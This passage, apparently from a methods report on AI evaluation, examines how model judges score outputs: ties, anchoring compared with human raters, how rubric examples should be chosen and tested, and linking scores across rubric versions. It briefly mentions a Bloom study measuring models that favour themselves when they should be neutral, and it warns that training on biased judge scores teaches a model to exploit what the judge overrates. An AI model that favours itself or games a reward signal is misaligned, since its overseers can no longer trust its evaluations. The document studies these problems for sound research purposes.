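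Lail and Markham's results show that a prompt can improve this ratio as well as worsen it. When they added a sentence about what mattered in each category of question, a response's scores on repeated calls varied as much as before, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. But the judge separated the four responses to a query better and produced fewer ties.

### Why rescaling cannot break a tie

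If a judge compresses its scores evenly, stretching them afterward restores the original spread, but rounding can prevent this. In this invented case, the judge's unrounded scores for four answers move halfway toward 7.5, and the judge then has to give whole numbers.

| Answer | Original impression | After compression | Score given | Score stretched back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 6.75 | 7 | 6.5 |
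| B | 7 | 7.25 | 7 | 6.5 |
| C | 8 | 7.75 | 8 | 8.5 |
| D | 9 | 8.25 | 8 | 8.5 |

Stretching the unrounded numbers would recover 6, 7, 8 and 9 exactly. After rounding, A and B have the same score, so no formula that uses only the score can separate them. Rounding does more damage when choosing the best answer than when comparing two systems over many questions, where some scores round up and others down, so much of the error averages out. It doesn't average out if most answers from both systems are already at the top of the scale.

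Rescaling has also had modest results on real scores. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human scores to correct each judge, then measured the typical error on other essays. Adding a constant to correct for harshness or leniency reduced the error from 191 points to 160. Adjusting the spread as well reduced it to 154, but that further drop is too small to be sure of. Matching the judge's scores to the human scores percentile by percentile did worse than either, with an error of 178 points.

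*TrustJudge* (2025) breaks some ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the model assigns to each, instead of using a single score. Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of giving one answer a 5 and a 90% chance of giving another a 5, and otherwise gives a 4. Both answers will most likely get a 5, but their expected scores are 4.6 and 4.9. The paper proves that two such judgments can get the same single score but different expected scores.

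Averaging several calls approximates the same thing when a developer can't see the probabilities. Lail and Markham report these tie rates for GPT-5.4:

| Prompt | One call | Average of eight calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 20.4% | 4.5% |
| With a sentence about the category | 17.4% | 3.2% |

If these are ties for first place, which counted as wrong answers, they made up about 70% of the errors with the standard prompt and one call. Averaging eight calls removed ties on about 16% of queries and raised accuracy by 9.8 points, so on balance the good response scored highest in about six in ten of those broken ties.

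Averaging can't help if the judge gives both answers a 5 on every call, but a direct comparison may. Landesberg asked GPT-5 to choose the better answer in 3,662 pairs that it had scored equally although their reference scores differed. It chose one in 97.9% of the pairs and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could evidently detect many differences that its scores didn't show.

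## Do model judges inherit human anchoring errors, or amplify them?

Human raters and model judges both give different scores when the example or number they are shown changes, so models may have learned this weakness from people. A model judge inherits a human error if the same change to the task moves its scores in the same direction as people's scores. It amplifies the error if the standardized effect, such as Cohen's d, is also larger for the model than for people. But people and models can reach similar scores for different reasons, in which case a remedy that works for people may not help a model.

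The best test would have people and models grade the same work with the same rubric, then change the reference example for both. Nobody seems to have published one, so the evidence comes from experiments that match only in some respects.

### People and models on similar grading tasks

The closest match comes from research on search engines, where assessors score how relevant a document is to a query. Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition*, found a contrast effect, in which people gave documents higher scores after a run of irrelevant ones than after more relevant ones.

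Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, tried the same thing with four models that are now old. They used documents with official relevance scores from 0 to 3. Each batch began with either all 3s or all 0s, followed by the same 2s, with four of each in shorter batches and eight of each in longer ones. The table shows their results for the 2s, averaged over ten queries.

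| Model | Score after four 3s | Score after four 0s | Gap | Gap in the longer batches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.37 | 1.86 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 1.67 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| LLaMa2-13B | 1.68 | 2.07 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| LLaMa2-70B | 1.65 | 2.04 | 0.39 | −0.05 |

In the short batches, all four models' scores shifted in the same direction as people's. In the longer ones, LLaMa2-70B's scores shifted slightly the other way. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may resemble a different human result, in which a highly relevant first document raised the score of the next one. But if people show both patterns, a shift in either direction will match one of them, so a match means little unless the human experiment used the same kind of batch.

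It is harder to say whether the models amplified the effect. Chen and colleagues don't report standard deviations, but scores between 0 and 3 with these averages can have a standard deviation of at most about 1.47, so GPT-4o's gap of 0.59 is a d of at least 0.40. Roegiest and Cormack (2016) report a related result for people in *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*. Assessors judged the same documents relevant 54% of the time when the surrounding documents came from random or uncertainty sampling, and 42% of the time when they came from a method that looks for relevant ones. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no judgment at these rates is about 0.5, so d is about 0.24.

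GPT-4o's effect looks larger, but its batches began with documents that were either all irrelevant or all highly relevant. The documents surrounding those that people judged probably differed much less in relevance. This difference could explain GPT-4o's larger effect even if GPT-4o and people were equally easy to influence.

Sunkavalli had people and models score the same work but did not vary the reference examples. On four sets of English school essays, the gap between the highest and lowest average scores from 11 model judges was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. A range across 11 judges will usually be wider than a gap between two people, but the model judges' standard deviation was also 8 to 15 times that of the human raters.

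Differences in strictness are a familiar error among human raters, and here the models differed far more. But the human raters had trained for the job, while the models had only a guide condensed from the official scoring materials. Part of the gap may therefore come from training, so untrained people would be a fairer comparison.

Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) found in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* that model judges don't all react in the same direction to other people's answers. If they simply inherited a human reaction, they should at least do that, since they all learned from human writing. Six judges scored answers to factual questions from 1 to 5, with and without seeing the answers of six other "people". These people all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong one, or split evenly. Their answers worked much like reference answers without scores.

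On questions designed to invite common misconceptions, Mistral-7B tended to score an answer higher when the other people's answers were right and lower when they were wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite, and Qwen2.5-7B's scores barely changed. Some of these changes may have been sensible, because six correct answers can help a judge notice a mistake. The experiment had no human judges, so it can't show which model reacted most like a person.

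*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) uses human scores as the standard for its model judges. The models scored whether pairs of database entries referred to the same thing, using prompts that revealed the label "match" or "non-match". Their rank correlations with the human scores were 0.78 to 0.87 on the non-matches but only 0.23 to 0.41 on the matches. The label could have pulled the models' scores for matches. But people had scored every match high, which left almost no human ranking for the models to agree with, and the paper says that the pattern doesn't establish anchoring.

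### Comparisons outside grading

The best-known claim of amplification is about moral choices. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting, than the people did. This result held in a second study with 490 people. In that study, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could change the recommended action.

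The omission bias fits the definition of amplification, but the preference for "no" doesn't, because the people in the study didn't have it. Neither result involves a grade, an example or a number, so both are weak evidence about rubrics.

Other work found smaller effects in models than in people. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) measured how far ratings of scenarios moved when the wording changed. Human ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 1.18 for Llama-3.1. Even ratings from Centaur, a version of Llama fine-tuned to imitate people in psychology experiments, moved by only 1.25.

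If the new wording changed what a scenario meant, the ratings should have changed too, so the models' smaller shifts may reflect a failure to detect the difference rather than a strength. A judge whose scores aren't affected by bad reference examples may also fail to benefit from good ones.

The type of model also matters. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, studied simulated price negotiations in which the seller tried to use anchoring. Models that reason at length before answering were less prone to anchoring. A claim that "models amplify human biases" would therefore need to specify both the model and the bias.

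### Why similar effect sizes prove little

Without a shared experiment, one can still convert separate results to a common measure. Barnes-Farrell and Weiss found a 0.97-point shift for depth of knowledge. Dividing that by the square root of 2.19, the variance within the three groups of students, gives a d of about 0.66.

The largest standardized effect that Kapetanovic and colleagues found when they added an earlier score to the prompt was 0.71, for Llama-3.2-3B. Put side by side, 0.66 and 0.71 suggest that the model is about as easy to influence as people, or slightly easier. Other ways of comparing the same two experiments give different answers:

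| Raters and change | Shift in points | Shift as a share of the scale | Cohen's d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students, depth of knowledge: most against least extreme examples | 0.97 | 16% | 0.66 |
| Students, ability to motivate: most against moderately extreme examples | 1.22 | 20% | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, earlier score added | 0.25 | 5% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1, earlier score added | 0.41 | 8% | 0.67 |
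| Claude Sonnet 4.5, earlier score added | 0.71 | 14% | 0.44 |

Llama-3.2-3B has a larger d than the students in the first row, but its scores moved less than a third as far, as a share of the scale. Its d is large because its scores varied little to begin with (their standard deviation was roughly 0.36 points). Claude's d is smaller than Llama's, even though Claude's scores moved almost three times as far.

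The choice of rows matters too. The second row comes from the same human experiment as the first and shows a clearly larger effect for people. Comparing the largest effects also favors the experiment that had more chances to produce a large one. If we average the most-against-least comparison over all four aspects of teaching, d is about 0.40 for people and about 0.36 on average over all eight judges.

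Even these averages come from dividing by different kinds of variation. The students' ratings varied because students disagreed and the seven instructors differed, while the judges' scores varied because the 20 texts differed and each model sometimes gave the same text different scores. If real differences between instructors made up just 15% of the students' variance, removing them would raise the first d from 0.66 to 0.71.

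The tasks were also very different. The students had examples with no scores attached, and the models were given an earlier score but no example, so even identical values of d would not show that models react to examples as people do.

Sunkavalli first compared halo indirectly, using model judges' scores on Portuguese essays and human scores on English ones. The analysis measured halo as the correlation left between separate sub-scores after a statistical model had accounted for the essay's quality. This correlation averaged 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for people, which wrongly suggested that the models had amplified the error.

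Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same English essays as the human raters and analyzed all the scores together:

| Essay set | Median judge | First human rater | Second human rater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

People now showed more halo than the typical judge. Including the judges in the analysis had raised the human raters' figures from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved, which seems right because the method of analysis can change the human result that much.

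### Similar results with different causes

People and models can respond almost identically for different reasons. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026), people and two models rated how much sense sentences made. Adding context raised the ratings of nonsensical sentences and lowered those of sensible ones. Llama's regression line nearly matched the human one. An existing theory attributes this compression of human ratings to cognitive load, the mental effort of handling more information. A little extra text may not burden a model in the same way. Random noise in the ratings could also flatten both lines.

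Memory is another likely difference between human and model judges. Murphy and Constans thought misleading examples might bias what raters recalled of a lecture. A model judge has both the example and the work in its prompt, so it need not rely on recall, but it may still give too much weight to whatever the example makes prominent. The difference is smaller for written work, which a person can reread.

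A model could come to follow a score in its prompt in at least two ways. It may have learned the habit from human writing. According to *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026), language models tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns of word use in their training data. If reviewers rarely praise a revised draft whose first version they disliked, a model could learn to score such drafts cautiously. Alternatively, the model may just copy the score because it is in the prompt.

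If a model copies the label it is shown, its scores should move toward that label, whereas a learned caution about revised work could have the same effect after a 1.0 as after a 3.9. GPT-4.1 showed both patterns in experiments by Kapetanovic and colleagues, depending on the task and the instructions. Huang and colleagues attribute anchoring to human-like patterns in the training data. Tracing anchoring to a model's early layers can't confirm that, because it only shows where the model processes a number, and a habit from any source could operate there.

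Models may show contrast within a batch without inheriting it from humans, since range-frequency theory predicts it for any judge that compares the items with one another. For the short batches in the relevance experiment, the theory's formula with equal weights predicts that the 2s will score about 0.3 after four 3s and 2.7 after four 0s. GPT-4o's averages were 1.08 and 1.67, so the gap was about a quarter of the predicted size. The level descriptions in the prompt may have kept its scores from moving further. The theory can't explain why LLaMa2-70B's scores shifted in the opposite direction in longer batches.

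One experiment indirectly tested whether a human explanation also applies to models. Psychologists have linked some personality traits, such as openness, to weaker cognitive biases. In *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) therefore told three models to imitate people with high or low levels of five traits. They repeated the relevance task in eight setups and counted how often each personality reduced the gap between the two kinds of batches.

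| Personality in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High openness | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Low openness | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| High neuroticism | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Low neuroticism | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| High agreeableness | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The researchers conclude that high openness and low neuroticism consistently help, but high openness helped GPT-3.5 in only two setups. Opposite personalities both helped Llama-3-8B in most setups, which suggests that the extra instructions changed its scoring in some more general way. The experiment did not measure accuracy, so a smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement. A judge that gave every document the same score would have no gap. Takenami and colleagues also found no significant link between personality and anchoring in their simulated negotiations.

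### How repeated use makes a shared error matter more

A model judge doesn't have to be easier to influence than a person for its errors to do more damage. Suppose that a rubric's example raises every score by b points, and that each judgment also has independent random error with standard deviation s. Averaging n judgments leaves the bias unchanged and divides the variance of the random error by n:

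expected squared error = b² + s²/n

With b = 0.4 and s = 0.6, this gives:

| Judgments averaged | From bias | From random error | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.045 | 0.205 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.0036 | 0.1636 |

The error never falls below 0.16, however many judgments the developer buys. Bias can easily be the larger part of the error. In Sunkavalli's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below the human scores on the Portuguese essays, which were scored from 0 to 1000. Repeated scores of the same essay typically varied by only about 43 points across the 12 judges. If we ignore disagreements about individual essays, averaging eight calls with that much variation would reduce the typical error only from about 194 points to 190.

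A panel of people who all use the same misleading example has the same minimum error. But a panel can average out its members' individual biases, which repeated calls to one model can't do. Suppose judges also differ in strictness, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points around the shared bias. Eight people who each score once have an expected squared error of 0.16 + 0.25/8 + 0.36/8, or about 0.24. Eight calls to one model have an expected squared error of 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.36/8, or about 0.46. Eight different models would help as much as eight people if their individual biases were equally independent, but the bias from the shared example would remain.

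Averaging can even make a wrong choice more reliable if an example favors answers that resemble it. Say that answer A deserves a 4.0 and answer B a 3.8, but B resembles the example and gets an extra 0.4 points. B now leads by 0.2 on average. With normally distributed random error of 0.6 points per judgment, this is how often B wins:

| Judgments averaged for each answer | B wins |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 59% |
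| 8 | 75% |
| 100 | 99% |

When a judge is biased toward the worse answer, the better answer still wins sometimes because of random error. If a developer averages out that error, the judge prefers the worse answer almost every time, and the developer may mistake this consistency for a sign of quality.

This matters most when the scores train another model. A misleading example affects one pile of essays when a teacher uses it, but can affect millions of scores when it is in a model judge's prompt. If those scores serve as rewards, training favors whatever the judge overrates, so even a small preference for answers like the example can lead the new model to produce them routinely. Guerra and colleagues warn of this for judges whose scores are influenced by other answers in the prompt. A developer can easily correct the prompt and rescore old answers, but a model already trained on the biased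 scores may need more training.

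## How should examples be chosen and tested for an AI evaluation?

No single set of examples works best for every judge and task, so a developer has to pick candidate sets and test them. Developers can start from published evaluations, some of which break the work into small criteria, while others use a scale with a written description and few or no examples.

### What published evaluations put in their rubrics

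*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate machine learning research. For each of 20 papers, the OpenAI team worked with one of the paper's authors to divide a successful replication into small requirements, such as writing the code for one experiment or obtaining one result. The judge passes or fails each of the 8,316 requirements separately, and the final score is the weighted share that pass. For each requirement, the judge receives the paper, the whole rubric and the most relevant files from the submission. For some papers, it also receives reference notes that the agent never sees.

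The team also tested the judge on submissions that human experts had graded. The judge they used, o3-mini, had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.49 for random guessing. (F1 combines the share of a judge's passes that are right with the share of true passes that it finds.)

Health evaluations often use criteria too. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), HealthBench Professional scores answers to 525 queries from clinicians against criteria that physicians developed for each case, then adjusts the scores for length. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, has 30 criteria for each case and sets a minimum number that an answer must cover.

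Evaluations of safety behavior are more likely to use a scale. Anthropic has used a tool called Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, one model simulates situations for the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcripts. Safety Research's *Scorers*, part of the tool's documentation, describes a default judge that scores transcripts from 1 to 10 on several dimensions, using a written description of each.

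Bloom, a related Anthropic tool, can take example transcripts. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (*Bloom*, 2025) used it to measure how often models favor themselves when they should be neutral, counting transcripts that scored at least 7 out of 10. Adding one example raised the measured rate, and further examples made less difference. The ranking of the models stayed fairly stable, with a Kendall's W of 0.66 (1 means identical rankings). But Bloom also uses the examples to invent its test scenarios, so the rate may have risen because the scenarios were better at eliciting favoritism, not because the judge gave the same behavior higher scores.

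Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* describes each score from 1 to 5 and makes examples optional. In its rubric for summaries, the descriptions of a 4 and a 5 list the same four qualities and differ only in the labels "Good" and "Very good". A judge can't learn the difference from those descriptions, so scored examples could help here.

### One scale or many small criteria?

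Replacing a rating scale with yes-or-no criteria prevents an example from changing what a "4" means, but the example can still influence how much the judge requires for a yes.

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) uses criteria for 528 of its 820 reasoning problems. In one problem, a historian asks where and when a meeting mentioned in a letter dated 1955 took place. The letterhead has a ZIP code, but the United States introduced ZIP codes in 1963. The three criteria are that the answer points out this discrepancy, says the letter is probably not authentic, and says the historian can't assume the meeting happened. An answer that calls the letter "a bit odd" might or might not meet the second criterion.

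In one example in GIM's grading prompt, a criterion requires side effects of iron supplements "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation", and an answer that mentions only cramps still meets it. This example could make a judge more lenient on every criterion that includes a list of examples, whatever its subject.

GIM's criteria are also not strictly yes or no. The judge gives each one a score s from 0 to 1 and states its confidence c, also from 0 to 1. For n criteria, the answer's score is:

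score = (sum of s × c) / n

If each criterion's score is multiplied by the judge's confidence, a criterion judged fully met with 0.7 confidence adds as much as one judged 70% met with full confidence. An example that only made the judge more confident would then raise the scores of good answers without changing any verdict.

Five judges graded every answer in GIM against small criteria, but some were still stricter than others, with average scores differing by up to 8.2 percentage points. Their Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) was 0.87 on quantitative reasoning but 0.68 on problems about following constraints.

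Small differences in strictness matter more when an answer has to meet every criterion. *InclusionMed* describes PhysicianBench, a benchmark that counts a case as successful only if all its checkpoints pass. Suppose a case has seven checkpoints, and a judge passes good work on each one 98% of the time. If the judge's errors are independent, a perfect answer passes all seven 87% of the time (0.98⁷). If an example makes the judge slightly stricter, so that it passes good work on each checkpoint 95% of the time, the figure falls to 70%.

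Splitting up the rubric does not always make scores more accurate either. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared a single prompt that asked for one overall score with the sum of separate yes-or-no judgments. The table shows the average distance from expert scores, as a percentage of the scale, for 48 answers about biology and 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA.

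| Judge | Biology: one prompt | Biology: separate items | DNA orders: one prompt | DNA orders: separate items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3 | 15.5 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5 | 14.8 | 10.5 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2 | 13.6 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.1 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 3.8 | 8.6 |

On the biology questions, separate items helped the three smaller judges and slightly hurt the two larger ones, though most of these differences could be due to chance. On the DNA orders, a single prompt was better for every judge. Dev and colleagues recommend a single prompt by default and report that it reduced errors by 9 to 25 percentage points. That figure comes from a comparison with different judge models using the same rubrics, so it is weak evidence on whether to use a scale or criteria. All of these judges are also old models now.

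Criteria make the most sense when experts can list the parts of a good answer in advance. A scale is more natural for qualities such as persuasiveness, where the whole matters more than the parts, and judges then rely more on examples.

### Which examples to include

| Examples in the rubric | Case for | Case against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | It costs nothing, and no unusual piece of work can mislead the judge | The judge has to guess what vague descriptions mean |
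| One full-mark answer | It doubles as an answer key and did best in Li and colleagues' comparison | It leaves the lower levels undefined, and a judge may mark down good answers that take another approach |
| The lowest and highest levels | They fix the ends of the scale | They don't show where the pass mark is, and very extreme examples can push ordinary work toward the middle |
| Every level | They show what each score requires, and they helped GPT-5 recognize the best clock drawings | They need the most expert scoring, good middle examples are hard to find, and every text adds its own quirks |

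A full-mark answer is the natural first choice for questions with a definite answer. For open-ended work with a pass mark, it makes sense to add one example just above the mark and one just below it.

Examples from the task being graded are more informative, but only examples from other tasks can be used across a whole evaluation. Examples from other tasks should differ from one another in topic, length and style so that the judge doesn't mistake a trait they share for quality.

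Showing an example's score label is usually better than hiding it. The label can shift scores toward its own value, but without it the judge has to guess the example's level and may treat a mediocre answer as an excellent one. Hiding the levels makes sense in a format like the mixed standard scale, as long as the scoring rule accounts for the examples' measured levels.

Examples written by a model need checking against real work, because a prompt that does well on synthetic answers can fail badly on real ones. Dev and colleagues used software to optimize their prompts, with examples drawn from synthetic answers. GPT-4.1's average error in grading how far chatbots had gone along with harmful requests rose from 10% to 47% of the scale, while GPT-4.1 mini's hardly changed. The software also rewrote the instructions, so the examples may not have caused the increase.

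### A test procedure

1. Collect answers from the full range of quality and from every kind of task, with extra ones near the pass mark. At least two experts score them independently, without seeing the candidate examples. Keep the candidate examples out of this set.
2. Grade the answers twice with no example, to see how much scores change by chance.
3. Grade them with each candidate set of examples.
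4. Swap the texts. Replace each example with another that experts gave the same score, and grade the answers again.
5. Cross text with label, so that each text appears with each score.
6. Compare the average, the spread, the rank order and the pass rate with the experts', along with the average distance from their scores.
7. Resample the tasks to see how far the results depend on which ones happened to be in the set.
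8. Repeat the test whenever the judge model changes.

Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* suggests a test set of 10 answers that deserve to pass and 20 that deserve to fail, including subtle failures. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and checked Bloom's judges against those scores. Test sets of this size can reveal a judge that misunderstands the task, but they are often too small to choose between similar sets of examples.

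This invented test has ten answers to ten different questions, scored from 1 to 10 with a pass mark of 7. It compares two candidate sets of examples. One has a single example worth 10, and the other has three examples worth 2, 6 and 10. The last column uses three other texts that experts also scored 2, 6 and 10.

| Answer | Experts | No example | One top example | Three examples | Three other texts |
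| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| F | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| G | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| H | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| I | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| J | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

| Measure | Experts | No example | One top example | Three examples | Three other texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
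| Average | 6.0 | 7.1 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| Standard deviation | 2.58 | 1.52 | 1.93 | 2.33 | 2.41 |
| Rank correlation with experts | n/a | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Answers that pass | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong pass or fail decisions | n/a | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average distance from experts | n/a | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Without examples, the judge's scores are too high and too close together. The rank correlations are nearly the same in all four conditions, so a developer who looked only at them would see no reason to add examples. The pass rate can also mislead. With one top example, the judge passes four answers, which is the right number, but only because it wrongly passes E and wrongly fails G.

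Swapping the three texts changes seven of the ten scores. If running the same prompt twice changes only two scores, most of the seven changes come from the texts, even though the experts considered the texts equally good.

Resampling means drawing ten answers at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and recalculating the difference between two conditions. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Three examples reduce the average distance from the experts by 1.0 point compared with none (interval 0.4 to 1.6) and by 0.5 compared with one top example (0.2 to 0.8). The two sets of three differ by only 0.1 (−0.4 to 0.6), so this test gives no reason to prefer either.

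The resampling has to be over tasks because repeated calls don't add tasks. Grading each answer 20 times would produce 200 scores, but still for only ten tasks. Gupta and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score when it judged the same transcript again. With a judge like that, treating the 200 scores as independent would make the interval about 4.5 (√20) times too narrow. If several systems answer each task, the resampling should keep their answers to that task together.

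Ten tasks are enough here only because the benefit is so large. The two sets of three examples differ by 0.3 points in their average scores, and the standard deviation of that difference across answers is 0.82. By the formula for comparing two AI systems, a developer would need about 60 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, since (2.8 × 0.82 / 0.3)² ≈ 59. A developer who tries many sets of examples should also check the best one on new answers, because the best of twenty sets will have done well partly by luck.

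For the crossed test, suppose the developer varies only the middle example. The table shows the judge's average scores for the ten answers.

| Middle example | Label: 6 | Label: 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text that experts scored 6 | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| Text that experts scored 8 | 5.3 | 6.3 |

The two correctly labeled examples, at the top left and bottom right, should lead to about the same average score because both describe the same scale. Here they do, and both averages are close to the experts' 6.0. If the bottom right average were much higher, the label would be raising scores more than the better text lowered them. If all four averages were the same, the example would not be affecting them, and the developer could remove it.

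Examples should be tested again with each new judge model. In *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which evaluates AI agents on replicating social science studies, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each scored the agents' work from 0 to 3 against an expert reference, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.40. Human raters agreed only moderately on this task, so it may just be hard to grade. Still, examples chosen to suit one of these judges could easily fail with the other.

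### Correcting the scores

Rotating the examples reduces the influence of any one text. In the invented test, averaging each answer's scores from the two sets of three gives both E and F a 6.5. Both now correctly fail, whereas each set alone had wrongly passed one of them. Judges should score every answer with every set, because otherwise some answers will face a stricter standard. Rotation can't remove a bias that all the sets share, such as a preference for long answers. Li and colleagues point out that averaging or voting over repeated scores still needs testing as a remedy for scoring bias.

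Linking makes scores from two rubric versions comparable. It needs a set of common items, which are answers graded with both versions. If the average and standard deviation of their scores are M₁ and SD₁ with the old rubric and M₂ and SD₂ with the new one, a new score x converts to the old scale like this:

converted score = M₁ + (SD₁ / SD₂) × (x − M₂)

Suppose an AI system averaged 7.1 last year, when the rubric had no examples, and its successor averages 6.6 this year with the three examples. The scores need converting before they can be compared, because the ten common answers averaged 7.1 with the old rubric and 6.1 with the new one. On the old rubric's scale, the successor's 6.6 becomes 7.1 + (1.52 / 2.33) × 0.5, or about 7.4. But with only ten common answers, the conversion has a margin of error of about 0.4 points, which is larger than the apparent improvement of 0.3.

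Developers should therefore keep old answers as well as old scores. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, part of Petri's current documentation, describes how to rescore saved transcripts without rerunning the model under test.

GIM links its five judges in a similar way, through a shared set of problems:

y = a(θ − b) + γ

Here y is the score after a transformation that stretches the ends of the scale, θ is the ability of the model under test, b is the problem's difficulty, and a is how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. The last term, γ, is the judge's leniency. Without it, ability estimates based on a single judge were off by up to 0.36 on average, on a scale where the tested models span about 3. Subtracting γ reduced this bias to about 0.06 or less. But Patel and colleagues warn that the correction works only for the five judges they calibrated, because a new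 judge's leniency is unknown.

A developer could also estimate a γ for each rubric version, but a constant can only correct a shift that is the same for all scores. Linking with standard deviations can also correct uniform compression. Neither method can restore the original ranking if the new examples changed it, and a link based on short factual answers may not hold for essays. Linking also doesn't make the scores accurate, because the old scale has its own errors.

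Adjusting a judge's scores to match human scores corrects those errors on average. The judge with no example was 1.1 points too generous, so the developer could subtract 1.1 from every score. The average would then be correct, but the average distance from the experts would fall only from 1.3 to 0.9, compared with 0.3 using the three examples. E and F would now correctly fail, but G and H would wrongly fail at 6.9, because they had received the same 8 as E. The correction also needs to be checked on answers that were not used to set it. It applies only to one judge, one rubric and one kind of work, and any mistakes in the human scores carry over into it.

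### What to disclose

A score is hard to interpret without the rubric used to produce it. Gupta and colleagues ask users of Bloom to cite its results together with the configuration file, which includes any example transcripts. For a rubric with examples, a report should include the full grading prompt, the source of each example, who scored it, the exact judge model and its settings, and the number of judge calls combined into each score. It should also include the rubric's version number, which should change whenever an example changes, even if the level descriptions stay the same.

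Some developers have good reasons not to publish everything. Dev and colleagues withheld two of their biology rubrics because they contained sensitive content. In such cases, a report can still give the number of examples, their levels and the results of the tests. For the second version of the invented rubric, this would be enough to warn readers against a false comparison:

| Item | What the report would state |
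| --- | --- |
| Rubric | Version 2, which adds three scored examples (2, 6 and 10) to version 1 |
| Source of the examples | Answers to other questions, each scored separately by three experts |
| Accuracy | Average distance of 0.3 points from expert scores on ten test answers |
| Effect of other texts at the same levels | Average 0.3 points higher; seven of ten scores changed |
| Difference from version 1 | Average 1.0 point lower and standard deviation 2.33 instead of 1.52 on the same ten answers |
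| Comparisons with version 1 | Only after rescoring old answers or converting the scores, with the margin of error |

Even within one version of an evaluation, raw scores may be less informative than the differences between systems. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) averages scores from three judges made by different companies, but it describes the results as meaningful mainly in relative terms because they depend on how many of the test scenarios could provoke each behavior. A chart comparing last year's scores with this year's should therefore show a break wherever the examples, the judge or the mix of tasks changed, unless someone has rescored the old answers.
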